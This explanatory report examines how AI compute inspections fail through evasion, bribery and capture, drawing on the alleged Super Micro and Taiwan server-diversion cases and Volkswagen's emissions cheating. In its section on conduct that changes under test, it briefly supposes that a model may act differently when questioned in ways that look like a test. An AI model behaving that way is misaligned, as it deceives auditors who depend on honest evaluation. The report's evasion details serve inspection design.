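# Corruption and Evasion in Inspections of AI Computing Power

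## What compute inspections check, and how they can fail

Compute inspections examine the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that own or rent those chips. Inspectors may check where the chips are, how many there are, who controls them, what the operator uses them for, or whether a company that trains large models follows the safety practices it has promised. The United States already runs such inspections to enforce its export controls. Legislators have begun to subject AI developers to outside scrutiny, and researchers have drafted inspection schemes for treaties that no country has yet signed.

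All of these arrangements depend on someone's report, which the inspected party (the developer, data-centre operator, chip buyer or state under scrutiny) can undermine in several old ways. It can hide facts from the person who writes the report, bribe that person, or gradually win over the agency that employs them. These methods put the whole inspection regime at risk, meaning the rules, people and instruments an authority uses to carry out its checks.

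### Why chips are the handle

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. Data, algorithms and the finished model are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, whereas chips are physical, expensive and scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power a good point of control. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning an owner can keep someone from using them, which is much harder with an algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable. Finally, a handful of firms dominate chipmaking, so an authority can start counting chips at only a few places.

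The quantity that most rules refer to is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made that figure a reporting threshold in 2023, and California's frontier-AI law of 2025 uses it too, although President Trump has since revoked the order. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a more realistic rate. The number of chips is the total work divided by the rate and the time:

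- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds of work
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

At eight chips to a server, that is about 3,600 servers. Each draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so the cluster needs about 36 megawatts, not counting cooling, and would be hard to hide in a warehouse.

An inspector who counts 29,000 chips learns what a site could have done in 100 days, but not whether the chips spent those days training a model or answering customers' questions. The chips also don't have to be in one building. Five thousand H100s would need about 580 days for the run, but six sites with 5,000 each would need about 96 if their operator could link them without losing speed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use 5,000 chips as an example of a modest holding that could join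 a larger covert run. They conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centres may be necessary against a well-resourced state.

### Three kinds of regime

End-use checks under export controls are the oldest kind of compute inspection and the only one with a long working record. An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the buyer said they would be. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts these checks. The department's Office of Inspector General describes the process in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer, either before shipment, to check that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to check that the goods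 are accounted for and being used as intended. A specialist rates the result "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified", and a supervisor reviews it. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

The Bureau of Industry and Security conducts few end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 1,840 in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. For China and Hong Kong, the Inspector General's auditors counted 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024 against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one check per ten thousand exports. Those exports include every sort of product, and specialists aim their checks at the risky ones, so a server full of AI chips is presumably more likely to be checked.

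Until recently these controls applied to the hardware. A BIS rule released in November 2026 extends them to people who use chips remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that they know will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. On the arithmetic above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is far below what a frontier training run needs. The rule also changes the inspector's task, because a visitor can see a rack of servers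 but cannot see who has logged in to it. BIS therefore expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

Audits of frontier developers under domestic law look at conduct more than hardware. They check how much compute a company used for a model, whether it ran the safety tests it described, and whether it guards the model against theft. Only part of this regime exists. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but legal duties to admit an outside auditor are newer and rarer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that oversight often relied on what AI companies chose to report about themselves, and that the rules of the time provided no practical way to make random spot checks. It proposed enlisting cloud providers, which already hold billing data and basic technical data on each customer. From these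 data, a provider could probably estimate how much compute a job used and whether the job was training or everyday use. It cannot tell which data went into the model or whether a particular safety test took place unless the customer shares its code and data.

Inspections to verify international AI agreements are still only a proposal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections at three types of site. In data centres, inspectors would match the chips' identifiers against a declared inventory, read activity logs and look for tampering. In chip factories, they would use the floor area and the number of lithography machines (the tools that print circuits onto silicon) to estimate the maximum output. At AI developers, they would review code and interview staff. These proposals are modelled on arms control. The New START treaty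 between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors at short notice when a member suspects cheating. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, given access, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. A state that wants to cheat also has more means of deceiving inspectors than a smuggler does, because it controls the site, the staff and the police.

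| Regime | In force? | What inspectors check | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks under export controls | Yes | Location, owner, quantity, use; remote users since November 2026 | State officers; exporters' own staff |
| Audits of frontier developers | In part | Training compute, safety practice | Regulators; third-party auditors; possibly cloud providers |
| Treaty verification | No | Location, quantity, use; safety practice in some designs | Treaty inspectors |

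### Who does the inspecting

The four types of inspector are paid by different sources, so they differ in what they could lose by reporting a damaging finding. A state officer earns the same salary whatever the inspection finds. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates, whose job is to do these checks, carried out about 88% of BIS's checks in fiscal year 2025. Other government staff who do checks can have mixed duties. The International Trade Administration, for example, mainly promotes American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had no reasonable assurance that the agency's personnel were qualified for end-use checks or carried them out impartially.

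The seller's own staff are becoming more important in inspections. According to CBS News's *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia promised at the end of November 2026 to visit customers' sites after delivery. It would also make some foreign cloud companies run its tracking software, whose readings would be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia knows its products better than any embassy officer, but it earns its revenue from the customers it would be checking and is itself subject to the export rules.

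A third-party auditor is a private organization, separate from both the regulator and the inspected party, that checks compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes letting BIS accredit such auditors to stretch its small budget, but no accreditation system exists. Treaty inspectors would work for an international body or a rival government. A rival's inspectors have little reason to go easy on their hosts, but the hosts have good reason to suspect them of spying, so negotiators tend to restrict what they may see.

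Some evidence can be collected without an on-site inspector. The Chip Security Act, still a bill before the US Congress in early December 2026, would let companies prove a chip's location by site inspection, sworn statement or a signal from the chip itself, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The signal would be a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a device about its identity, state or location.

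### Evasion, bribery, extortion and capture

Evasion is defeating an inspection by hiding or faking what an honest inspector sees. US prosecutors allege something similar in the Super Micro case, which concerns servers bound for China. Bribery is giving an inspector a private benefit in return for a false or softened report. Extortion is when an inspector demands payment by threatening a false or exaggerated report. Capture is an overseer's lasting bias towards the interests of those it oversees, without a payment for any particular report.

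Two questions separate these. Does the inspector know the truth? And does the inspector gain from hiding it?

| | Knows the truth? | Gains from hiding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No |
| Bribery | Yes, or has agreed not to look | Yes, through a benefit tied to this report |
| Extortion | Yes | Yes, by threatening to misstate it |
| Capture | Often, though may avoid finding out | Yes, but through a career or a relationship |

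Evasion and corruption need different remedies. A better camera helps inspectors find hardware hidden behind a false wall, but it doesn't stop an officer who watches the footage from filing a false report.

An inspector who takes money to skip one hall of a data centre is taking a bribe, even if the inspector never learns what was inside, because a report that certifies the whole site is false and the inspector knows it. Extortion, by contrast, can end in an accurate report. If an operator has broken no rule, an inspector can still threaten to report 200 missing chips unless the operator pays. Once paid, the inspector correctly reports that every chip is present. Checking that report against the facts would reveal nothing wrong, but the operator has learned that obeying the rules does not protect it.

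Suppose an officer spends two days at a remote data centre and the manager pays for dinner. The dinner is a bribe if it is given in return for something, however little it costs. That would be the case if both of them understood that the manager would not have paid for an officer who planned to write a harsh report. A manager who buys dinner for every visitor and expects nothing in return is not bribing the officer, although years of such dinners may well lead to capture. Outsiders can rarely tell what the two understood. US federal ethics rules avoid this problem by limiting gifts regardless of motive. With some exceptions, an official may accept no more than $20 in gifts from one source on one occasion, and no more than $50 from that source in a year.

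An inspector who hopes for a job with the inspected company may gain by knowingly softening their findings. This is not bribery if the company has offered nothing. If the hope influences the inspector's reports visit after visit, it is capture of a single inspector. It becomes bribery once the company promises the job in return for a favourable report, because a bribe need not be cash. Investigators can search messages and phone records for a promise, but the only sign of a hope is a run of lenient reports.

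The last case is an inspector who is too poorly equipped to check anything useful, such as one who can count closed server cases but can't tell which chips are inside. This looks like evasion, because the inspector doesn't know the truth and gains nothing from hiding it. It is evasion if the operator has swapped the chips for cheaper ones, a trick that the weak equipment made easy. If the operator has done nothing, there was no evasion, only an inspection that could not identify the chips. The honest rating is then "unverified", and the harm comes when somebody records "favorable" instead.

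Incapacity is common enough to be a plausible alternative to corruption when an inspection regime misses a violation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500 licence applications on top of its enforcement work. When the Inspector General's auditors reviewed 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong, they found that officers had never carried out 23 of them. Another 13 had ended in an unsatisfactory rating, but the specialist had not added the Chinese parties to the bureau's watch list. The auditors attributed the lapses to weak supervision and reported no bribes. BIS managers did not know about the missed checks until the auditors told them.

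## Evasion: deceiving an honest inspector

The most detailed public account of evasion in a compute inspection comes from a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a server maker in San Jose, California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was a senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, but that plea does not prove the allegations against Liaw, who denies the charges, or Chang, who has not appeared in court.

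### The alleged scheme

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had an export licence. To get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly forged records that named Company-1 as the end user.

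Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), Company-1 accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue over the two years. Anyone who questioned its orders was therefore questioning a noticeable part of Super Micro's revenue.

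The number of servers is less certain than the money. An eight-chip server of this kind costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $510 million would buy about 1,000 to 1,700 servers, with 8,000 to 13,600 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips, more than the 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, released by its headquarters, quotes an FBI official as referring to only "hundreds of servers". The New York prosecutors' version quotes him as referring to "significant quantities", which fits these estimates better. Some reports give a count of 2,107 servers, but that number appears in neither statement and remains unverified.

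### How the checks allegedly failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang is also said to have helped Company-1 control what the auditors could access, and to have helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

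Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. DIGITIMES reported that the auditor's role was to keep scrutiny away from the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts the indictment's allegation that the defendants used encrypted messages to coordinate how to hide the scheme from the company's compliance team.

To deceive inspectors, the defendants allegedly prepared thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025, in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Some of the same replicas were there in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment check. Before that check, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas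 and their boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit.

The Justice Department describes all this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not give the officer's rating. Prosecutors brought charges about three months later, so the replicas did not protect the scheme for long, but by then Company-1 had been buying for most of two years.

If the indictment is right, the people who held up the shipments had noticed that the orders were out of proportion to the customer, so it is unfair to them to say, as a commentator told Fortune (2026), that the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function". The comment also understates the failings of the system around them, which gave them no way to keep a hold in place against a senior executive and no evidence about the customer that had not passed through the customer's or the executive's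 hands. A call to the landlord named in a lease, for example, might have exposed the lease as false. A visit to the data centre to check the electricity meter might have done so too.

Most of the alleged steps were evasion, but the removal of the holds and the "friendly" auditor are harder to place.

| Alleged step | Aimed at | Type |
|---|---|---|
| False end-user records, false leases | Super Micro's compliance team | Evasion |
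| Replicas in August 2025 | Super Micro's auditors | Evasion |
| Replicas, moved labels and false statements in December 2025 | Commerce officer | Evasion |
| Removing shipment holds | Super Micro's compliance team | Evasion if done by lying; pressure from above if done by rank |
| "Friendly" auditor | Super Micro's audits | Bribery if the auditor got something for it; otherwise favouritism or capture |

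It is unclear whether the "friendly" auditor got anything in return. The Justice Department mentioned no payment to an auditor in its statements. The charges it announced in March 2026 were for conspiring to break export-control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and did not include bribery.

An evader can also combine a replica with a lenient auditor. A replica that ten minutes of examination would expose is good enough for an auditor who only intends to glance at it, and it gives the auditor an excuse if anyone asks questions later. An investigator who finds that a crude replica passed an audit therefore has reason to investigate the auditor too.

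### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts: the three announced in March and one to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to his defence.

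Super Micro is not a defendant. In a March 2026 letter, Supermicro (2026) presented itself as a victim of the scheme. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the three men had deceived both the federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Liaw left the board, and the company cut ties with all three. Two independent directors then led an internal inquiry with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. Fortune (2026) reported that the two firms would also work with BDO, Super Micro's auditor.

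The inquiry ended in August 2026. Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigators had reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of others. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and did not find that the company had sold controlled products directly to buyers or places it knew to be restricted. The company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith. It dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and the board adopted all the recommendations for stronger export compliance.

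These findings could all be true even if prosecutors prove every count. Liaw was no longer a "current" manager by then, and a front company exists so that the manufacturer does not sell directly to a restricted buyer. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, noted that the company gave few details, and that authorities in Taiwan had detained four of its employees for questioning the month before. The US grand jury is seeking records on the company's compliance programme and internal controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial reporting, has also issued a subpoena.

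In 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor in the middle of an audit. A board member, Susie Giordano, led a review that covered export controls among other things. She examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the rules or knew of any diversion. By the prosecutors' dates, the alleged scheme was under way during her review.

The 2024 review did find lapses in procedure. One was a consulting arrangement with a former finance chief that the company had not disclosed to EY. The company blamed the lapses on David Weigand, who was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, and promised to start looking for a new finance chief immediately. It appointed one in October 2026, nearly two years later (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*).

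### What a random sample can show

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one transaction in 20 involved Company-1, as its share of revenue suggests, and the reviewers picked at random, the chance that all 11 involved other customers was 0.95^11, or about 57%. The reviewers' real chance of picking a Company-1 transaction may have been higher, since reviewers often choose the largest or riskiest deals, and share of revenue is only a rough guide to share of transactions. But even a reviewer who pulled a Company-1 file would have found papers naming Company-1 as the end user.

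An inspector can use the same calculation to work out how many servers to check at a site. Suppose 5% of the servers on the operator's list are missing, and the inspector asks to see servers chosen at random from the list.

- The chance that any one chosen server is present is 0.95.
- The chance that n chosen servers are all present, so that the inspector finds nothing, is about 0.95^n.
- For a 95% chance of finding a gap, 0.95^n must be no more than 0.05.
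- That requires n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, so 59 servers.

A sample of about 60 servers is therefore enough, and the size of the site hardly matters. The inspector needs to check 59 servers at a site with 10,000 and 57 at a site with 1,000. The sample can be smaller at a smaller site because each server checked leaves fewer places where the missing ones could be, but the difference is large only at small sites. If 5 servers are missing from a site with 100, checking 45 is enough. The share of servers that is missing matters far more. If 20% are missing, a sample of 14 is enough, but if only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300.

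This helps a small agency, but only if the inspector chooses which servers to check. If the host chooses them, or knows in advance which serial numbers the inspector will ask for, it can make sure those servers are present. The calculation also assumes that the host hasn't put replicas in place of the missing servers. If it has, and the test exposes a replica with probability d, each draw finds a missing server with probability 0.05 × d rather than 0.05, so the inspector needs a larger sample.

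| Chance that the test exposes a replica (d) | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 10% | 598 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

The middle rows are optimistic because they treat each replica as an independent chance for the test to work. Replicas from one workshop are likely to pass or fail together. If the test consists of reading a sticker, and somebody has moved the genuine stickers onto the replicas, d is zero, and reading every sticker in the warehouse would not expose them.

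Inspectors would probably have caught the alleged scheme by checking only a few servers if their test had worked. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China, so most of those in the warehouse may have been fake. If nine servers in ten are replicas, a reliable test of two chosen at random will expose at least one replica 99% of the time. Inspectors could have tested a server by switching it on and giving it some work, since the replicas did not function. A stronger test would use attestation by the chips themselves, so that nobody needs to trust a label.

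Such a test is hard to arrange because a server of this kind draws about 10 kilowatts, which a storage warehouse may not be able to supply, and an export control officer may not know how to run the server. An inspector could have a few randomly chosen machines moved, under constant watch, to a place with enough power. Without a test, the inspector should give a rating of "unverified".

Long storage is a warning sign, because a firm that has paid several hundred thousand dollars for each server has a strong reason to plug them in. A thousand working servers would use around 10 megawatts. Some honest buyers have to wait for their building to be finished, but they can usually show inspectors the building.

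### What a visit to a declared site cannot reveal

Even a perfect test covers only the servers on the list. A random sample can reveal that a declared chip is missing, but it cannot find an undeclared chip, which has no chance of being drawn.

Undeclared sites were the main weakness of nuclear inspections before the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors access to more places and more information.

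The corresponding remedy for chips is to start from a list that the inspected party did not write. Manufacturers know how many chips they made and to whom they sold them. If a country's companies have bought 100,000 chips and declared sites account for 90,000, then 10,000 are missing even if every declared site passes inspection. This comparison works only if the sales records are right, and smuggling can make them wrong. On paper, the servers in the Super Micro case belonged to a company in Southeast Asia, so an inspector using sales records to count chips in China would have missed them. Looking for the buildings instead would be slow, because 5,000 H100s need a little over 6 megawatts before cooling, which is not unusual for an ordinary data centre or a factory.

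A developer can also divide a training run so that each part stays below a threshold. The six linked sites of 5,000 H100s each could together complete 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days, but each site would contribute less than 1.7 × 10^25. An honest inspector at any of them could read genuine logs and correctly report a job far below the threshold, while the total goes unreported. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model in stages, perhaps through different subsidiaries, and each stage is small enough to escape notice.

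Part of the remedy has to be in the rule itself. California's frontier-AI law counts later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications towards a model's total compute, so a developer cannot lawfully reset the count by calling the next stage a new project. Someone must still find out that the stages belong together, which requires records that trace the model from stage to stage and show the compute used at each one. An auditor can then compare those records with the cloud providers' bills. Visiting one server hall helps very little with this.

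A customer in a restricted country can rent compute abroad without anyone falsifying an inventory. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, in working order, and their owner may be an honest cloud provider. Inspectors doing an end-use check will find every server in place and rate the result "favorable", while the customer trains a model on those servers over the internet. US rules have covered some of this remote use since November 2026, but the evidence is in contracts, payments and login records rather than in the building. A front company can also open the account, just as it might place a purchase order for chips, and the provider will see a legitimate customer unless it asks who owns the company and who is doing the work.

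Honest inspectors could miss all of these even if they did their jobs perfectly, because the flaw is in what they were assigned to check. The remedy is to compare records across sites and companies: chips made against chips declared, compute billed against compute reported, and account holders against their owners. The inspected party then has to keep several separate sets of records consistent, including some that belong to other firms.

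### Conduct that changes under test

An audit of a developer examines behaviour, which the inspected party can change during the audit. The best-known example of this is Volkswagen's cheating on US emissions tests. Before approving a diesel car for sale, regulators had it driven on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and measured the exhaust. Volkswagen installed software that recognised these conditions from clues such as the car's speed and the movement of the steering wheel, which hardly turns on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

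The laboratory staff were honest and their instruments worked. The cars they tested were real Volkswagens that ran clean during the test. In this respect the deception was better than a warehouse of replicas, because there was no fake object to discover and measuring the exhaust more closely in the laboratory would not have helped. Testing more cars would not have helped either, because if every car runs clean on the rollers, testing 6,000 of them gives the same result as testing 60.

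Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by taking cars that had passed on rollers and driving them on ordinary roads with portable instruments in the back. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, and California and federal regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. The company admitted to the software only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next year's models.

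A developer could do something similar with or without special software. It might show auditors one version of a model and give customers another, or run its promised safety tests carefully while auditors are on site and skip them when a product is late. The problem can even arise without the company intending it, if a model responds differently to questions that look like a test.

For a developer, the equivalent of the road test is evidence from ordinary operation. Auditors can query the model through a customer account that the developer cannot recognise as theirs. They can compare a digital fingerprint of the model they tested with that of the model in service, provided they take the second fingerprint themselves. They can also ask for logs from a period before the developer knew an audit was coming. A company that runs its safety tests only when watched would have a gap in those logs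 and would have to forge records to hide it.

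## Bribery: buying the inspector's report

A smuggler with the inspector's help can pass an inspection without a warehouse full of replicas. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged eight people over 130 servers that Super Micro had built around Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China because people who took part in a site inspection hid what they knew from their own companies. Taipei Times (2026) reported that a ninth person faces charges only in a related case about money taken from a distributor. This is the clearest alleged case of insiders defeating a compute inspection, though no court has ruled yet and Nvidia disputes the charges against its employee.

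### The September 2025 visit

The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, was a Taiwanese server trader. To buy B300 servers, it had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, declare who would use the servers and where, and promise not to resell them. For an order of eight or more, sales and technical staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site, according to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*.

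Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's owner and general manager began planning in February 2025 to resell servers through a company in Japan. According to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, they got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist by "unidentified means". A senior sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan office, surnamed Lin, then allegedly explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right papers. Albatron Technology, which distributes Super Micro's products, bought the servers on Flying Tiger's behalf and advanced the money, so Super Micro never examined where Flying Tiger's funds came from. A project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space, allegedly helped make it look as though Flying Tiger had leased enough of it.

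The inspection took place at Chief Telecom on 10 September 2025. Lin attended, as did Chang, a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office (no connection to the Steven Chang of the New York case). Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the site did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A data-centre lease normally states how much power the landlord must supply, but a quotation is not binding.

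Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, relaying DIGITIMES, says the inspectors found a working site that could not run the order and no one spoke up. According to UDN's more precise account of the indictment, some inspectors did not know about the shortfall because Chang, Lin and others hid it from them. The scheme therefore combined evasion, aimed at the honest inspectors, with alleged collusion by their colleagues.

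Chang then emailed Nvidia executives that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers. If Chang wrote only that a visit had taken place, he may have been telling the truth. Nvidia could have required him to state the contracted power in kilowatts and attach the lease. He would then have had to admit the shortfall or invent a figure that anyone could have checked with the landlord.

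### The 74 servers that left and the 56 that did not

Super Micro delivered the servers in batches of 2, 64 and 64. When Flying Tiger's original buyer could not pay, Albatron's general manager, surnamed Lu, allegedly introduced a customer in China. A second Chinese customer came through Long Wins, a trading company whose owner was friends with another Super Micro sales manager, surnamed Wang. UDN reported the following shipments.

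| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route | Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China | First |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | Second |
| February | 24 | Through Indonesia | First |
| April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Second |
| Stopped by May | 56 | Declared for Japan | First |

Customs officers became suspicious of the last 56 servers and demanded a Taiwanese export permit for strategic high-tech goods. The customs agent applied for one, allegedly with false documents he had pasted together from parts of Super Micro's website. Meanwhile, Taiwan's Coast Guard had come across his false export papers while investigating a drug-smuggling case, according to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Investigators raided the suspects on 20 May 2026, and the Coast Guard seized the 56 servers.

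Customs and the Coast Guard caught the scheme, with some luck, eight months after the site visit, when 57% of the order had already gone. Neither relied on Chang's email. Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Those arrests came after a second round of raids in June, and investigators detained Chang in July.

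### Charges, confessions and denials

IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls* explains that breaking a US export rule is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, which has no law specifically against exporting advanced AI chips to China. The prosecutors instead charged the eight with forging documents and breach of trust, which broadly means betraying a duty to look after someone else's interests. They did not charge anyone with bribery. Taiwan's main bribery offences concern public officials, so prosecutors tend to charge a company's own corrupt inspectors with breach of trust.

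This charge treats the employers as the victims. Prosecutors say that Nvidia and Super Micro suffered damaged reputations, falling share prices, compulsory checks on their exports, and penalties for late deliveries. But Nvidia says its employee did nothing wrong, and told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication" that he knew of the diversion, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. It also took its objections to Taiwanese political officials, who replied that they had no role in the case. The prosecutors still call Chang the core figure, and said in November that no official had approached them about the case, according to World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*.

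The dispute is about what Chang knew. A growing company may order servers before it has anywhere to put them, so a shortage of space does not prove that he was corrupt. When reporters asked Nvidia about earlier sales to buyers without enough space, it called a startup's growth plan "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The allegation about money is harder to explain innocently. Prosecutors say Chang hid that Flying Tiger lacked funds and that the payment came from a Chinese company. But according to UDN, the Chinese customers became involved only after the first two servers had arrived, so it matters when Chang learned where the money was coming from.

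Two of the accused, Lu of Albatron and an electronics dealer surnamed Ho, confessed to everything and cooperated, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years for Chang, Lin, Wang and the owner of Long Wins. Lu was at the site visit, so he may be able to say what the others knew, but he also has a reason to shift the blame. His account will be more convincing if emails and payment records support it.

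Nobody has accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing as companies. Super Micro says it has cooperated throughout and has "zero tolerance" for lawbreaking. Days after the seizure in May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Super Micro needed to strengthen its checks. Super Micro replied that its policies were in line with those of companies like Nvidia, and called for an industry-wide solution. Flying Tiger and Albatron did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

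### The gain from one false report

Reports disagree on whether about $21 million was the profit from the scheme or the value of the goods. In July, IBTimes UK and others described roughly 50 servers "worth around $21 million". The prosecutors' August statement shows that it was profit. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, prosecutors said that Flying Tiger's owner and general manager gained $21,205,531 from 74 servers after deducting the cost of the goods.

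Other estimates of the servers' value fit this reading. In May, prosecutors put the market value at about $316,000 per server, Taiwan News reported. A New York Times article, which The Business Times republished as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, valued the 74 servers together at nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. If $21.2 million were their total value, each would have been worth only about $287,000, less than either estimate.

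- $21,205,531 ÷ 74 servers ≈ $287,000 profit per server
- $287,000 × 130 servers ≈ $37 million if the whole order had reached China

None of these reports gives an inspector's salary, so this comparison assumes that an experienced US export control officer earns $150,000 a year and a Taiwanese customs officer $30,000. The profit on one server is then almost two years' pay for the American and more than nine years' pay for the Taiwanese officer. But one inspector's report opened the way for all 130 servers, so the relevant figure is the $37 million that the smugglers could expect to make, or about 250 years of the American's salary. If they paid the officer a tenth of that, they would still keep more than $33 million.

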